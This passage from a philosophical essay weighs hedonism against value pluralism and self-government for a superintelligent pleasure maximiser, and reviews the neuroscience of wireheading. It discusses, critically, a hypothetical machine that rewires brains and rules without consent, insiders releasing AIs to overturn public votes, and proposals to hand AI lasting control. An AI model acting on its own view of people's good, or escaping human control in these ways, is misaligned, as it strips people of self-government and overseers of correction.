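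Company takes a lot of computation for a similar reason. If a thousand simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental picture of 999 others, which makes 999,000 pictures. A thousand people living alone on separate islands need only some simulated trees and rocks. (Real people don't know everyone, so the computation wouldn't grow quite so fast.) Suppose company made each mind twice as happy but tripled the computation needed to run it. The machine would then simulate everyone alone. It might not even have to give up the extra happiness, since if it could set moods at will, it could make people perfectly content alone. To save more computation, it could also leave out plans, the ability to change one's mind, and memory, which Bostrom's minimal minds already lack.

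The essayist thinks that happy simulated lives might be good, but that a universe filled with endless repetitions of one excitable butterfly's sip of nectar would not be. Many readers will agree, and anyone who does rejects hedonism, because we assume that the butterfly universe contains more pleasure than the simulated lives.

### Why "pleasure may require a full life" doesn't help

A hedonist may answer that this will never happen. Perhaps only conscious beings can feel pleasure, and perhaps a being is conscious only if it has memories, desires and a sense of itself as lasting through time. If so, the machine would have to create something like full lives to produce pleasure.

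The essayist doubts that human lives are the best possible source of pleasure, because evolution didn't select for that and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were. But even if the hedonist is right about consciousness, there is still a problem, which the essay illustrates by comparing pleasure with GDP. Suppose a finance minister insists that GDP is what ultimately matters. You describe a country where GDP soars and everyone is miserable, and he replies that this could never happen, since GDP and wellbeing always rise together. If he agrees that such a country would be a failure, then he cares about the misery and was using GDP as a stand-in for wellbeing. In the same way, a hedonist who reassures us that there will be no loops has admitted that the loops would be bad.

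This is convincing as a test of what someone values, but it doesn't establish what the machine would do. If pleasure does need a full life, the machine will create full lives, and pluralists will have less to fear from a theory they still think is false. The argument also doesn't refute a hedonist who says the loops would be fine. The essayist finds that position "pretty absurd" but can't show it is inconsistent.

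The hedonist could instead amend her theory to count pleasure only when it is part of something like a human life. The essayist admits that this would remove the worry. But if pleasure is the only good, it is unclear why it should matter whether the pleasure is part of such a life. And if such a life requires beliefs and plans, the pleasures of some animals would no longer count, which few utilitarians would welcome.

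Desire theorists face the same difficulty, since the machine could create minds with one easily satisfied wish and no wish to go on living, grant the wish, and switch them off.

### Leaving out one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer who founded LessWrong, made a more general version of this point in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He thinks that humans have many values, which evolution put together without any plan and no single principle summarises. If a machine's goal omits just one of them, he argues, the future could lose nearly everything that makes it worth having.

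Yudkowsky's example is boredom. A machine that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition would work out the best experience available and replay it forever. He compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted.

One very plausible part of this argument is that a maximiser will give up all of a value that its goal leaves out for the slightest gain in something the goal includes. A pleasure maximiser would therefore eliminate novelty even if keeping it meant only slightly less pleasure.

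The comparison with a phone number is more doubtful, because it depends on values being multiplied rather than added. Suppose a future scores 10 out of 10 for pleasure, friendship and knowledge, but 0 for novelty. Adding the scores gives 30 out of 40, which would be a wonderful future with a serious flaw, but multiplying them gives zero. Whether to add or multiply probably depends on which value is missing. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, because without it there would be nobody for anything to be good for. Novelty is harder to judge, though it is difficult to see how two people could have a friendship if they repeated one conversation forever. Adding seems right for music, since a world without it would be sadder than ours but hardly worthless.

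Yudkowsky's warning also applies to pluralists who want to build their own superintelligence. They would have to list everything that is good and decide how much each item counts, and they don't agree on either.

### How much the other goods would have to count

Adding a few goods to pleasure wouldn't necessarily save us from hedonium. The earlier comparison gave a present-day person 1 unit of pleasure an hour on 2,400 watts, and a minimal mind 10 units an hour on 20 watts. Now let the person's friendships, knowledge and freedom be worth another *w* units an hour. The two uses of energy are equally good when

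(1 + *w*) ÷ 2,400 = 10 ÷ 20

which makes *w* 1,199. A pluralist who simply adds everything up will therefore replace the person unless those other goods are worth about 1,200 times as much as the pleasure.

The machine could also create digital people with memories, friends and projects, and they would be stronger competitors. If they ran on 100 watts and had the same 10 units of pleasure, their other goods would have to be worth 40 units an hour, or four times their pleasure. Plenty of pluralists might accept that figure, but someone who thinks that pleasure counts for most might not, and she would end up with hedonium despite having rejected hedonism. (All these quantities are invented, apart from the 2,400 watts.)

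Adding other goods to their list is therefore not enough for pluralists to rule out hedonium. They might also say that pleasure is worth little outside a life, as the happy-lives essay suggests, or that extra pleasure matters less and less once there is plenty of it. Either claim means giving up the simple addition that makes the formula for V attractive.

### What hedonists can say in reply

Muehlhauser wrote the LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* for people who think we could make a superintelligence safe by telling it to maximise pleasure. He asks them whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, then send them and the machine into deep space so that nobody could ever interfere. Most say no. He also cites evidence that wanting and liking are partly separate in the brain, and concludes that we don't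 act for the sake of pleasure alone. A hedonist can fairly reply to this, as to surveys of what people want, that wanting something doesn't make it good.

One commenter asked who Muehlhauser was arguing against. Muehlhauser's evidence refutes the view that people desire only pleasure and that an AI should give them whatever they desire, but a hedonistic utilitarian needn't accept either claim. She can grant that a man wants to visit Costa Rica and see his sister succeed, and still hold that only the enjoyment makes his life better. The commenter seems right, so any argument from our desires still has to explain why the things we desire are worth having.

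Hedonists also say that we value other things because they please us. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) traces even our wish to stay out of the experience machine to pleasure, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires. On this view, truth and real friends have usually made us happier than illusions, so we come to want them even when an illusion would feel better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument depends on a very strong claim about human motivation, and that the experience machine looks like a counterexample to it. Even if that claim were true, the origin of a desire would not settle what its object is worth. A boy may take up the piano for his mother's praise, for example, and later love music for itself.

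De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a different explanation for cases like the deceived businessman, where both lives feel the same. A novelist who writes her book, unlike one who only dreams that she has, gives something to other people. We may be noticing that the real life does more good and mistaking this for a benefit to the person living it. That could well explain part of our reaction to the novelist. It works less well for the businessman, because we don't seem to be thinking about what he contributes when we pity him for being surrounded by liars.

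People may also refuse the machine because they think it would kill them. The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that the memory loss it requires might replace your consciousness with someone else's. Christopher Belshaw similarly argues that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to be rivalling Proust would find it odd, unless the machine had changed them a great deal. A hedonist who thinks the machine would kill them can refuse it without valuing reality at all. Nozick's story is meant to rule out this danger, but people may not absorb that.

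Finally, hedonists say that our intuitions about strange cases are weak evidence. The experiments give them some support, since answers shift by dozens of percentage points when the wording changes, and Löhr found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people. If Sinhababu's debunking argument is right, we should discard such intuitions altogether. A reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that people who refuse the experience machine are even sincere, and predicted that if anyone could easily get one, our streets would be deserted. He may be right, but that wouldn't necessarily make the machine good for its users, since people also take heroin and we don't usually conclude that it is good for them.

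But unreliable intuitions don't help hedonists much unless they have something better to rely on. If the surveys are too noisy to refute hedonism, then the 55 per cent who chose the machine for Boris don't support it either. And not every judgment about a strange case rests on a misunderstanding. Some people will wrongly imagine boredom in the endless proposal, as they do with the blank wall, but others may understand that the man is delighted every time and still think that filling a galaxy with such moments would waste it. They already know how the moments feel, so a hedonist who wants to change their minds has to show them that they are wrong about what matters.

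## The view that people should govern their own lives

Even if a doctor is certain that an operation would make a patient happier, the doctor may not operate if the patient understands the risks and refuses. Most of us accept this without settling what makes a life go well. Some people think the same rule applies to the machine. They could agree that pleasure is the only good and that the machine's plan would produce the most of it, but still deny that anyone may impose the plan on people who refuse.

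A value pluralist can count freedom as one good among several without believing that people should govern their own lives. A machine built to promote all these goods would trade some freedom for friendship or pleasure whenever the exchange looked favourable, and nobody could stop it. People who believe in self-government object to anyone having that much power over others, whatever they use it for.

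### Autonomy, domination and knowing best

One argument is that running your own life is good in itself. John Stuart Mill, though a utilitarian, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. On this argument, a woman whose bakery fails through her own decisions has still had the good of running her own life, which she would have lacked if a kind manager had secretly made the bakery succeed.

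But if autonomy is a good, a machine could try to maximise it. It might forbid a woman to join a strict convent, because she would make fewer choices there. Most people who value autonomy would think this is wrong. To explain why, they have to say that we should respect each person's autonomy, even when overriding one person's choice would lead to more choosing overall.

A different argument is about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that we are unfree if someone else can interfere in our lives at will, even if they never do. A slave with a gentle master may go where he likes, but only because his master lets him. A singleton would have this power over everyone. Even if it never interfered, people would have no vote, court or foreign country to turn to if it started.

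A hedonist can reply that slavery is terrible because masters are cruel or might become so, and because slaves have to live in fear and flatter them. A machine with a fixed goal has no moods, and nobody gains by flattering it. This answers the complaint about fear, but a slave also has no say in how he lives. People ruled by the machine would have no say either, because they couldn't campaign to change V the way citizens can campaign again after losing a vote. Hedonists and republicans will probably never agree on whether this wrongs a person who is contented and unafraid, and it's hard to imagine an experiment that would help.

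Parents rule children without their consent, but they are bringing up someone who will later decide for herself, and a court can take her away if they treat her badly. People ruled by the machine would never gain the right to decide for themselves.

Mill also thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This is a strong argument against government meddling, since no minister knows which of two sisters would enjoy nursing. The argument may be weaker against a superintelligence, which might know this.

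### A ruler that really does know better

Suppose a man of thirty is deciding whether to leave his village for a job abroad. The machine has studied his brain and predicted his reactions correctly thousands of times, and it expects him to be miserable abroad. In this case, Mill's claim that a person knows his own interests best is false.

Even so, the machine's knowledge only gives it a reason to tell him its prediction. If he still wants to leave, he may not believe the prediction, in which case the machine can show him its record. Or he may believe it and think the job is worth doing anyway. Then the machine's superior knowledge of what will please him is irrelevant, because he is deciding what matters to him.

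Mill added that judgment, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use. If the machine steers a man away from every bad job, he may never learn to choose a good one. The machine could answer that he'll never need to. Anyone who thinks he should learn anyway has to say that being able to choose is worth something apart from its results, which is the argument from autonomy again. So the claim that people are the best judges of their own good adds little if we assume that the machine knows better. It has more force against any machine we might actually build, because we would have to find out whether it knew better, and complaints from the people it ruled would be some of our best evidence that it didn't.

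On this view, the man may still ask the machine to pick all his jobs, just as we already let doctors and route planners make decisions for us. The objection applies once he can't reverse his decision to delegate, or once the machine also starts choosing for his neighbour, who never asked it to. Mill thought that even a willing man should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose.

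In *Rule by AI*, a blog interview with Anthropic's AI model Claude, Koenfucius (2026) asked how an AI ruler should balance comfort and control. Claude answered that the ruler should work hard against pain that nobody chose, such as disease and poverty, and protect people's freedom to take on difficulties like a risky climb. Most people would much rather live under this ruler than under one that maximises V, but the ruler would still decide which pains people had really chosen.

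### Does freedom make people happier?

If freedom makes people much happier, a pleasure maximiser might leave them free in order to increase pleasure. There is some evidence that freedom has this effect.

In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), Ronald Inglehart and colleagues compared national surveys taken between 1981 and 2007. Happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data, and it tended to rise more where people came to feel they had more choice over their lives. This is only a correlation. Cheerful people may feel freer, and countries that became freer often became richer too.

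*Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (Frey and Stutzer, 2000) compared Swiss cantons and found that people were more satisfied where citizens could more easily force referendums. Foreign residents, who couldn't vote, benefited less, which suggested that having a say was pleasant in itself and not only a way to get better policies. But *Direct democracy and life satisfaction revisited* (Dorn et al., 2008) repeated the analysis with newer data and more controls, and found no robust link.

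Trials can separate cause from effect better, though the best known are small and old. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin worked with 91 residents of an American nursing home. On one floor, staff told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, gave each a plant to look after, and let them choose which night to see a film. On another floor, staff told residents that they would be taken care of, nurses watered the plants, and staff assigned the film nights. Three weeks later, nurses rated 93 per cent of the first group as improved and 71 per cent of the second as more debilitated. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. That difference could easily be due to chance, and something else about the floors might explain the results, because everyone on a floor got the same treatment.

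Richard Schulz ran a similar trial the same year, in which students visited people in a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others couldn't choose but knew the times in advance, and they did just as well. Both groups did better than residents whose visitors came unannounced. In a follow-up, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the residents who had benefited declined after the visits stopped.

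A machine whose only goal was pleasure would have some reason to let people make choices and not to take those choices away suddenly. But Schulz's result suggests that a reliable timetable might benefit people as much as control does. The surveys also measure how free people feel, which a machine could raise without giving anyone real power.

A bigger problem is that all these studies describe people with the brains they have now. Findings about what people enjoy can't protect their freedom from a machine that can change what they enjoy. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of pleasure a day under the machine's orders and 12 when she is free, because she hates taking orders. The machine could free her. It could also alter her brain so that obeying feels as good as freedom does now, and then give the orders that lead to the most pleasure, which might bring her to 15. If she hated orders more, the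 machine would only have a stronger reason to remove that dislike.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

In September 2026 this became a dispute about particular companies. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that critics credit to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that utilitarians have so much influence over AI development that they endanger humanity. Utilitarians could be dangerous without wanting human extinction. If the public voted to limit AIs' power and keep people in charge, a utilitarian who expects far more wellbeing from happy AIs might think the vote locks in a much worse future, and might release AIs capable of overturning it.

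The essay cites people who have defended somewhat similar views. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than we are to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though the essay acknowledges that he was comparing AIs with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

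The essay's evidence about employees is weaker. Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are one well-connected person's estimates, not survey results, and not everyone who expects AI to be morally superior is a utilitarian. The essay also lists marriages and a shared house that connect leaders of Anthropic with founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many utilitarian members. These ties are evidence that utilitarian ideas circulate at the company, but very weak evidence of what anyone there would do after losing a vote. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

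Utilitarians can also favour human control, as long as they doubt that AIs would be happy or well designed. Effective altruists have worked hard to prevent human extinction. But a utilitarian who lost those doubts would have much less reason to respect the vote, so a narrower version of the charge still holds.

Another reply is that the essay assumes utilitarianism is false because its conclusion is unwelcome, and that slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied for them. The essay does spend much more time describing what impartiality leads to than arguing against it. But the example of slavery doesn't support the machine's case, since someone who believes people should govern their own lives can condemn slavery without adding up anyone's welfare.

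The proposed remedy is more troubling. AI Frontiers suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the US government might block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" within the companies. That would mean judging employees by their moral beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with letting people live by their own values. Forbidding any employee to release an AI to overturn a public decision would protect the vote without inquiring into anyone's beliefs.

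### Care that fades with distance

The essay recommends a different ethical theory, which Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, sets out in full. Each person should maximise

S = Σ c(i) · w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c(i) measures how much of the person's own identity that being carries, in the form of shared memories, values and relationships. When several beings carry the same piece, they split the credit for it. A husband who alone remembers the early years of a marriage with his wife gets half the credit for them, while someone who merely speaks the same language gets almost nothing. If c were 1 for everybody, this would be utilitarianism. If it were 1 for the person and 0 for everyone else, it would be egoism.

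Hendrycks estimates the weights for a typical person, scaled so that all existing beings together add up to 1:

| Who | Weight of the individual or group |
|---|---|
| The person herself | 0.577 |
| Her spouse | 0.093 |
| Her only child | 0.085 |
| An AI companion, if it is sentient | 0.070 |
| The family dog | 0.0038 |
| 7.8 billion foreign strangers, all together | 0.0049 |

This explains why a mother may save her own child before two strangers. It also has consequences that few people would call common sense. The dog gets 78 per cent of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. And since everyone else together has a weight of 0.423, one unit of wellbeing for the woman counts for more than giving one unit to each of the other beings on Earth. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and says we all have reason to uphold norms against cruelty to strangers. Better estimates would change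 the numbers, but each stranger will always get very little weight, because the credit for what billions of people share is divided among them.

The theory blocks replacement by sheer numbers, but not by very intense pleasure. A trillion AIs that share only general knowledge with us would split one small piece of credit, so adding another trillion would hardly change the total. But suppose general knowledge makes up 1 per cent of a community's identity, and AIs that carry only that part replace everyone. The community's score is then 0.01 times the AIs' average wellbeing, which is an improvement if they are more than a hundred times as happy as the people were. Hendrycks himself imagines an AI that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human can. He would say that it has no connection to the community. That is nearly right for hedonium without memory or language, but less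 clear for blissful digital people who speak English and know our history.

Eigenism also gives a reason not to rewire people. Someone in permanent bliss soon has little in common with the person she used to be, so the bliss hardly counts as hers. But it doesn't give her a right to decide for herself. Hendrycks hopes that a long shared history will lead AIs to care for us as parents care for an infant. Infants don't govern themselves, and an AI that cared for us in this way could still choose our jobs.

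### Handing over the pen

By late 2026, people in AI were using the word "handoverism" for the plan to give a superintelligence lasting control. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of the idea in "Against Against Handover". He wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should simply prompt it with "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

A benevolent mind might notice that people want to run their own lives and arrange the universe so that they can. The machine that maximises V would be benevolent only if hedonism were true, and even then it would give nobody a say.

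In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou answers, "I do not consent". He was about to become a father, and he doesn't want his daughter to grow up in a future someone else designed. He argues that no person or society has a single will that a machine could discover and carry out. Each of us is a coalition of competing wishes, and a permanent settlement between them would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He also says everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first.

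Zhou's claim about power-seekers fits most human rulers, but not a machine assumed to have no interests of its own. His point about permanent losers still applies to such a machine. Under V, someone who wants danger, God or an unhappy masterpiece loses for ever unless the machine removes the wish. Zhou hopes that if power-hungry people ever give an AI control over humanity's future, it will remember objections like his and give that control back. Alexander's benevolent machine might do that, but a pleasure maximiser would do it only if that produced the most pleasure.

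AI developers mostly deny that they plan a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak all reject it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Like Critch's figures, this is one person's estimate.

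Refusing a handover is easier than finding an alternative. Barak suggests keeping people in charge through monitoring and trustworthy AIs that stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. But this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, anyone who insists on self-government has to oppose building even a machine with much better values than V.

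### Life as a well-kept pet

Elon Musk has said that once superintelligence exists, humans will be "like pet Labradors". In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research published a poll of just over 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country's adults, on futures of this kind. Two-thirds rejected a future in which, as Koenfucius describes the question, people would live like well-cared-for "pet dogs", blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control.

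Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, also reports that 68 per cent of the poll's respondents said humans should make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. On a world without work, 65 per cent disliked the idea, 20 per cent liked it and 15 per cent were unsure. Teslo stresses that the questions were about the futures AI companies hope for, not about disasters.

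*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI, pointing out that its last slide was about which messages increase "support for Democrats". This is a reason for some caution about the pollster, but it doesn't show that the later poll was biased. Wording also matters a great deal with questions like these, as the experiments on Nozick's machine showed. "Pet" is a demeaning word for a person, so some people might reject the label and still accept free housing, excellent health and an AI that runs the government well. The question also combines comfort with loss of control, so the answers don't show how much comfort people would give up to stay in charge.

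For someone who believes people should govern their own lives, a refusal in the poll counts even if the person refusing is wrong about what would make them happy, just as a patient's refusal counts in the doctor's surgery. A hedonist can reply, as with the experience machine, that people often don't want what is good for them, which would be fair if the poll were only evidence about wellbeing. The choices of the other third count too. Some of them may really want the dog's life, and their neighbours have no more right to forbid it than the superintelligence has to impose it, as long as the people who choose it can change their minds.

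## Can drugs or brain stimulation keep people happy?

Anyone who accepts the dog's life will want the contentment to last, and the machine's plan to alter brains depends on whether contentment can last. If artificial highs always wear off, the machine will have to improve people's circumstances instead. Its world will then look much more like the one value pluralists want, at least until it can make hedonium. So whether artificial highs can last matters most to the dispute between hedonists and pluralists.

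People who put ending suffering first need less than lasting bliss, because Pearce's plan only requires moods that stay above neutral. People who value autonomy would object to forced bliss even if it lasted forever. But the biology still matters to them, because someone who can't stop pressing a button that stimulates her brain has lost the freedom to change her mind.

### Pressing the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner published the founding experiment in 1954. Olds had put an electrode in a rat's brain and was using a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). An X-ray suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, though *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*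 notes that nobody confirmed this.

Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves. In Olds's experiments, when the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each later hour. When it delivered current, they pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour. Olds called the stimulated sites "pleasure centers".

*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) points out that Olds and Milner never measured whether their rats would starve themselves to death, as people often say the rats did, because the researchers killed them to examine their brains. In the 1960s, Aryeh Routtenberg did find rats that gave up food for stimulation, but he recorded only their weight loss and kept them alive.

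*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes rats that received constant current in the medial forebrain bundle, a main pathway of the reward system, for up to six weeks. Their weight fell at first, levelled off within three weeks and then rose. The paper presents this as refuting the story that rats starve themselves for such stimulation, but these rats never had to choose between eating and pressing a lever for the current.

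The best-known human case is a man called B-19. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in his brain to try to make him heterosexual. B-19 was 24, depressed, epileptic and in police custody for possessing marijuana. He pressed a button that stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 times on another occasion. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" and protested each time someone took the device away.

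Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, doubt that B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath never quoted him as saying that the stimulation felt nice, and it made him want sex and more stimulation without satisfying him. They may be too sceptical, because *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) mentions "subjectively reported" pleasure and euphoria. But Heath was assessing his own treatment without controls, and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of reading what he wanted into the data.

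Heath himself had evidence that people stimulate their own brains for reasons other than pleasure. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients. One, who had narcolepsy, said that the button for his septal region made him feel "good". According to José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind*, this patient also felt as if he were building up to an orgasm, which he never reached. The other patient most often pressed a button that gave him annoying stimulation. He felt he was about to recover a memory and kept pressing to bring it into focus.

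In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and found that it also gave her erotic sensations. She used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn its dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access, then demanded the stimulator back. By the end she was often anxious and almost completely inactive. A machine that judged her happiness by how often she turned the dial would have greatly overestimated it.

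### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, explain such cases by distinguishing two processes that normally occur together. "Wanting" is the motivation to pursue something, and "liking" is the pleasure of having it. They use quotation marks because both processes can affect behaviour without our being aware of them. Berridge measures "liking" by filming facial reactions to tastes. Rats, apes and newborn babies all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

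Dopamine seems to drive wanting rather than pleasure, though textbooks used to call it the brain's pleasure chemical. Rats that have lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant pathways still lick their lips at sugar as much as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, enjoy sweet tastes normally. When Berridge and Valenstein stimulated rats in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site where rats will press a lever to stimulate themselves, the rats ate at least four times as much but showed no more liking for sugar. If anything, they seemed more disgusted by it.

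A rat may therefore keep pressing the lever without enjoying the stimulation, because each burst of current makes it want the next one. Robinson and Berridge (2024) apply the same idea to addiction in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*. They think drugs make the wanting system increasingly sensitive, so craving can grow without any increase in pleasure.

Cocaine raises dopamine and feels wonderful, which seems to contradict the claim that dopamine produces wanting rather than liking. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that cocaine also releases the brain's own opioids, which do produce liking, and that people may mistake intense wanting for pleasure. The second suggestion is harder to test, because it isn't clear what would show that someone who reports feeling euphoric is wrong.

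Modern patients provide some of the best evidence that wanting is distinct from liking. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer's group stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a reward area close to Heath's sites, in people with severe depression. The patients reported no liking and usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. But one man suddenly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral and went the next day, and a woman wanted to take up bowling again after twelve years. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that other electrodes might produce real pleasure, but they don't think most of the famous ones did.

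### Small places that amplify pleasure

Liking seems to depend on much smaller targets, the hedonic hotspots that supply Muehlhauser and Helm's "pleasure gloss". Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. The one in the nucleus accumbens takes up about a tenth of that structure. An opioid drug injected there at least doubles a rat's liking for sugar, while the same drug injected a little further back halves it. If researchers block either the accumbens hotspot or the one in the ventral pallidum, stimulating the other no longer has any effect.

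Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot in an area that receives signals about smell. They injected three drugs there, which raised liking reactions to weak sugar water to between 173 and 198 per cent of normal. But the drugs produced no such reactions before the sugar arrived. A hotspot seems to make a pleasant thing more pleasant without creating pleasure on its own.

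This is at most a small obstacle for the machine, which could supply the sugar water too. Rats come to prefer places where they have received opioids in the accumbens hotspot, so the injection may be pleasant by itself in a way that doesn't show on a rat's face. But the preference could also reflect wanting rather than pleasure. Nobody has tried such targeted drug injections in people, so we don't know how they would feel.

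### Why a repeated high wears off

Another problem with drugs that act on the right chemicals is tolerance. With repeated doses, the drug's receptors become less responsive, so the same dose has less effect. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed the opponent-process theory, in which the brain also responds to a pleasure with an opposite reaction that starts slowly, outlasts the pleasure, and grows stronger each time.

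Suppose a drug produces 10 units of pleasure for an hour. At first, the opposing reaction subtracts 2 units during that hour and during each of the next three. The user feels 8 units of pleasure for an hour and then −2 for three hours, so the dose yields 8 − 6 = 2 units overall. After months of use, the reaction has grown to 8 units. The user now feels 2 units of pleasure for an hour and then −8 for three hours, so the dose yields 2 − 24 = −22. A machine that maximised V would have started giving the drug and later stopped.

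Animal experiments partly support this. In 2002, Serge Ahmed and colleagues gave rats cocaine for six hours a day and found that they gradually needed more current before they would work for brain stimulation, as if their whole reward system had become less sensitive. But the brain doesn't always adapt this way. The review *Heroin and its metabolites* cites an experiment in which morphine still made brain stimulation more attractive to rats after several weeks of intermittent doses. How strongly the brain reacts probably depends on the drug and the time between doses.

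Turchin and Denkenberger claim that electrical stimulation avoids tolerance because it acts on neurons directly. The essay *Wireheading Done Right* makes the same claim about both tolerance and the bad feeling after a high, and concludes that bliss from electrodes doesn't seem to diminish over time. The main evidence is that animals keep pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains. This shows that they still want the stimulation, but in Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting can persist while the pleasure fades.

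The explanation is also too simple, because neurons can adapt to current as well as to chemicals. Neurologists treat severe tremor with electrodes in the thalamus, and in some patients the benefit fades over the years, although they disagree about how much of this is due to adaptation rather than worsening disease. Portenoy's patient kept trying to turn up her stimulator, which may also be a sign of adaptation. The claim may still be true of some sites, but nobody has tested it by stimulating intense pleasure in a person for months and asking throughout how it felt.

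### The patient who wanted to be a bit happier

The closest test to this lasted minutes. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a 33-year-old German man who had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his doctors raised the voltage, he rated himself happier and less anxious. At the highest setting he felt fantastic but said it was almost too much, so they settled on a lower one. The next day he asked his doctors to turn it up a little so that he could be a bit happier over the coming weeks, and they refused.

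His case counts against the view that accumbens electrodes produce only wanting, since he described happiness in his own words. But the electrodes may have been in slightly different places, and relief from anxiety could account for much of his happiness. A hedonist might ask what right the doctors had to refuse, because he wasn't delirious and wanted only a small increase. They were responsible for treating an illness, and he no longer felt ill. A machine that maximised V would have granted his request, then ignored his opinion that the top setting was too much, unless feeling that way reduced his pleasure.

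Trials of deep brain stimulation for depression show that doctors are far from being able to set moods at will. Researchers count a patient as responding if their depression score falls by a set amount, usually half. Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2015) treated 30 patients, and 20 per cent responded with the stimulation on, compared with 14 per cent with it off. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) stimulated a different part of the brain in 90 patients, and after six months 20 per cent had responded with it on and 17 per cent with it off. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

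A Dutch trial went better, perhaps because the doctors first spent up to a year adjusting each patient's settings. Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) found that 10 of 25 patients responded. Sixteen patients then had periods with the current on and off, without knowing which was which. Their depression scores averaged 13.6 with it on and 23.1 with it off. The difference is large, but losing a treatment that had been working may itself have made some patients miserable.

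In 2025 Valerie Voon and colleagues reported on 26 patients in China with electrodes reaching two connected brain areas, including the nucleus accumbens. Half responded to the stimulation, and about a third had hardly any symptoms left, but the trial had no comparison group.

When the treatment does work, the benefit seems to last. Helen Mayberg's group followed 28 patients for up to eight years, and from the second year onwards at least half of those still in the study were responding at each check. This is the best evidence that electrical stimulation can keep working without tolerance setting in, but the lasting benefit was relief from depression, and most of these patients were far from bliss. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes the lever-pressing rat as a "mirror image of depression", full of the drive that depressed people lack. An electrode that restores wanting could help a depressed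 patient a great deal, because someone who goes bowling again may enjoy it. It would do less for a person who already wants things and hopes to enjoy them more.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, has been cheerful for decades without drugs or electrodes. Doctors noticed her in her sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has a common variant of the FAAH gene and a rare deletion next to it. Together they reduce the activity of an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the brain makes, and her blood contains unusually high levels of anandamide.

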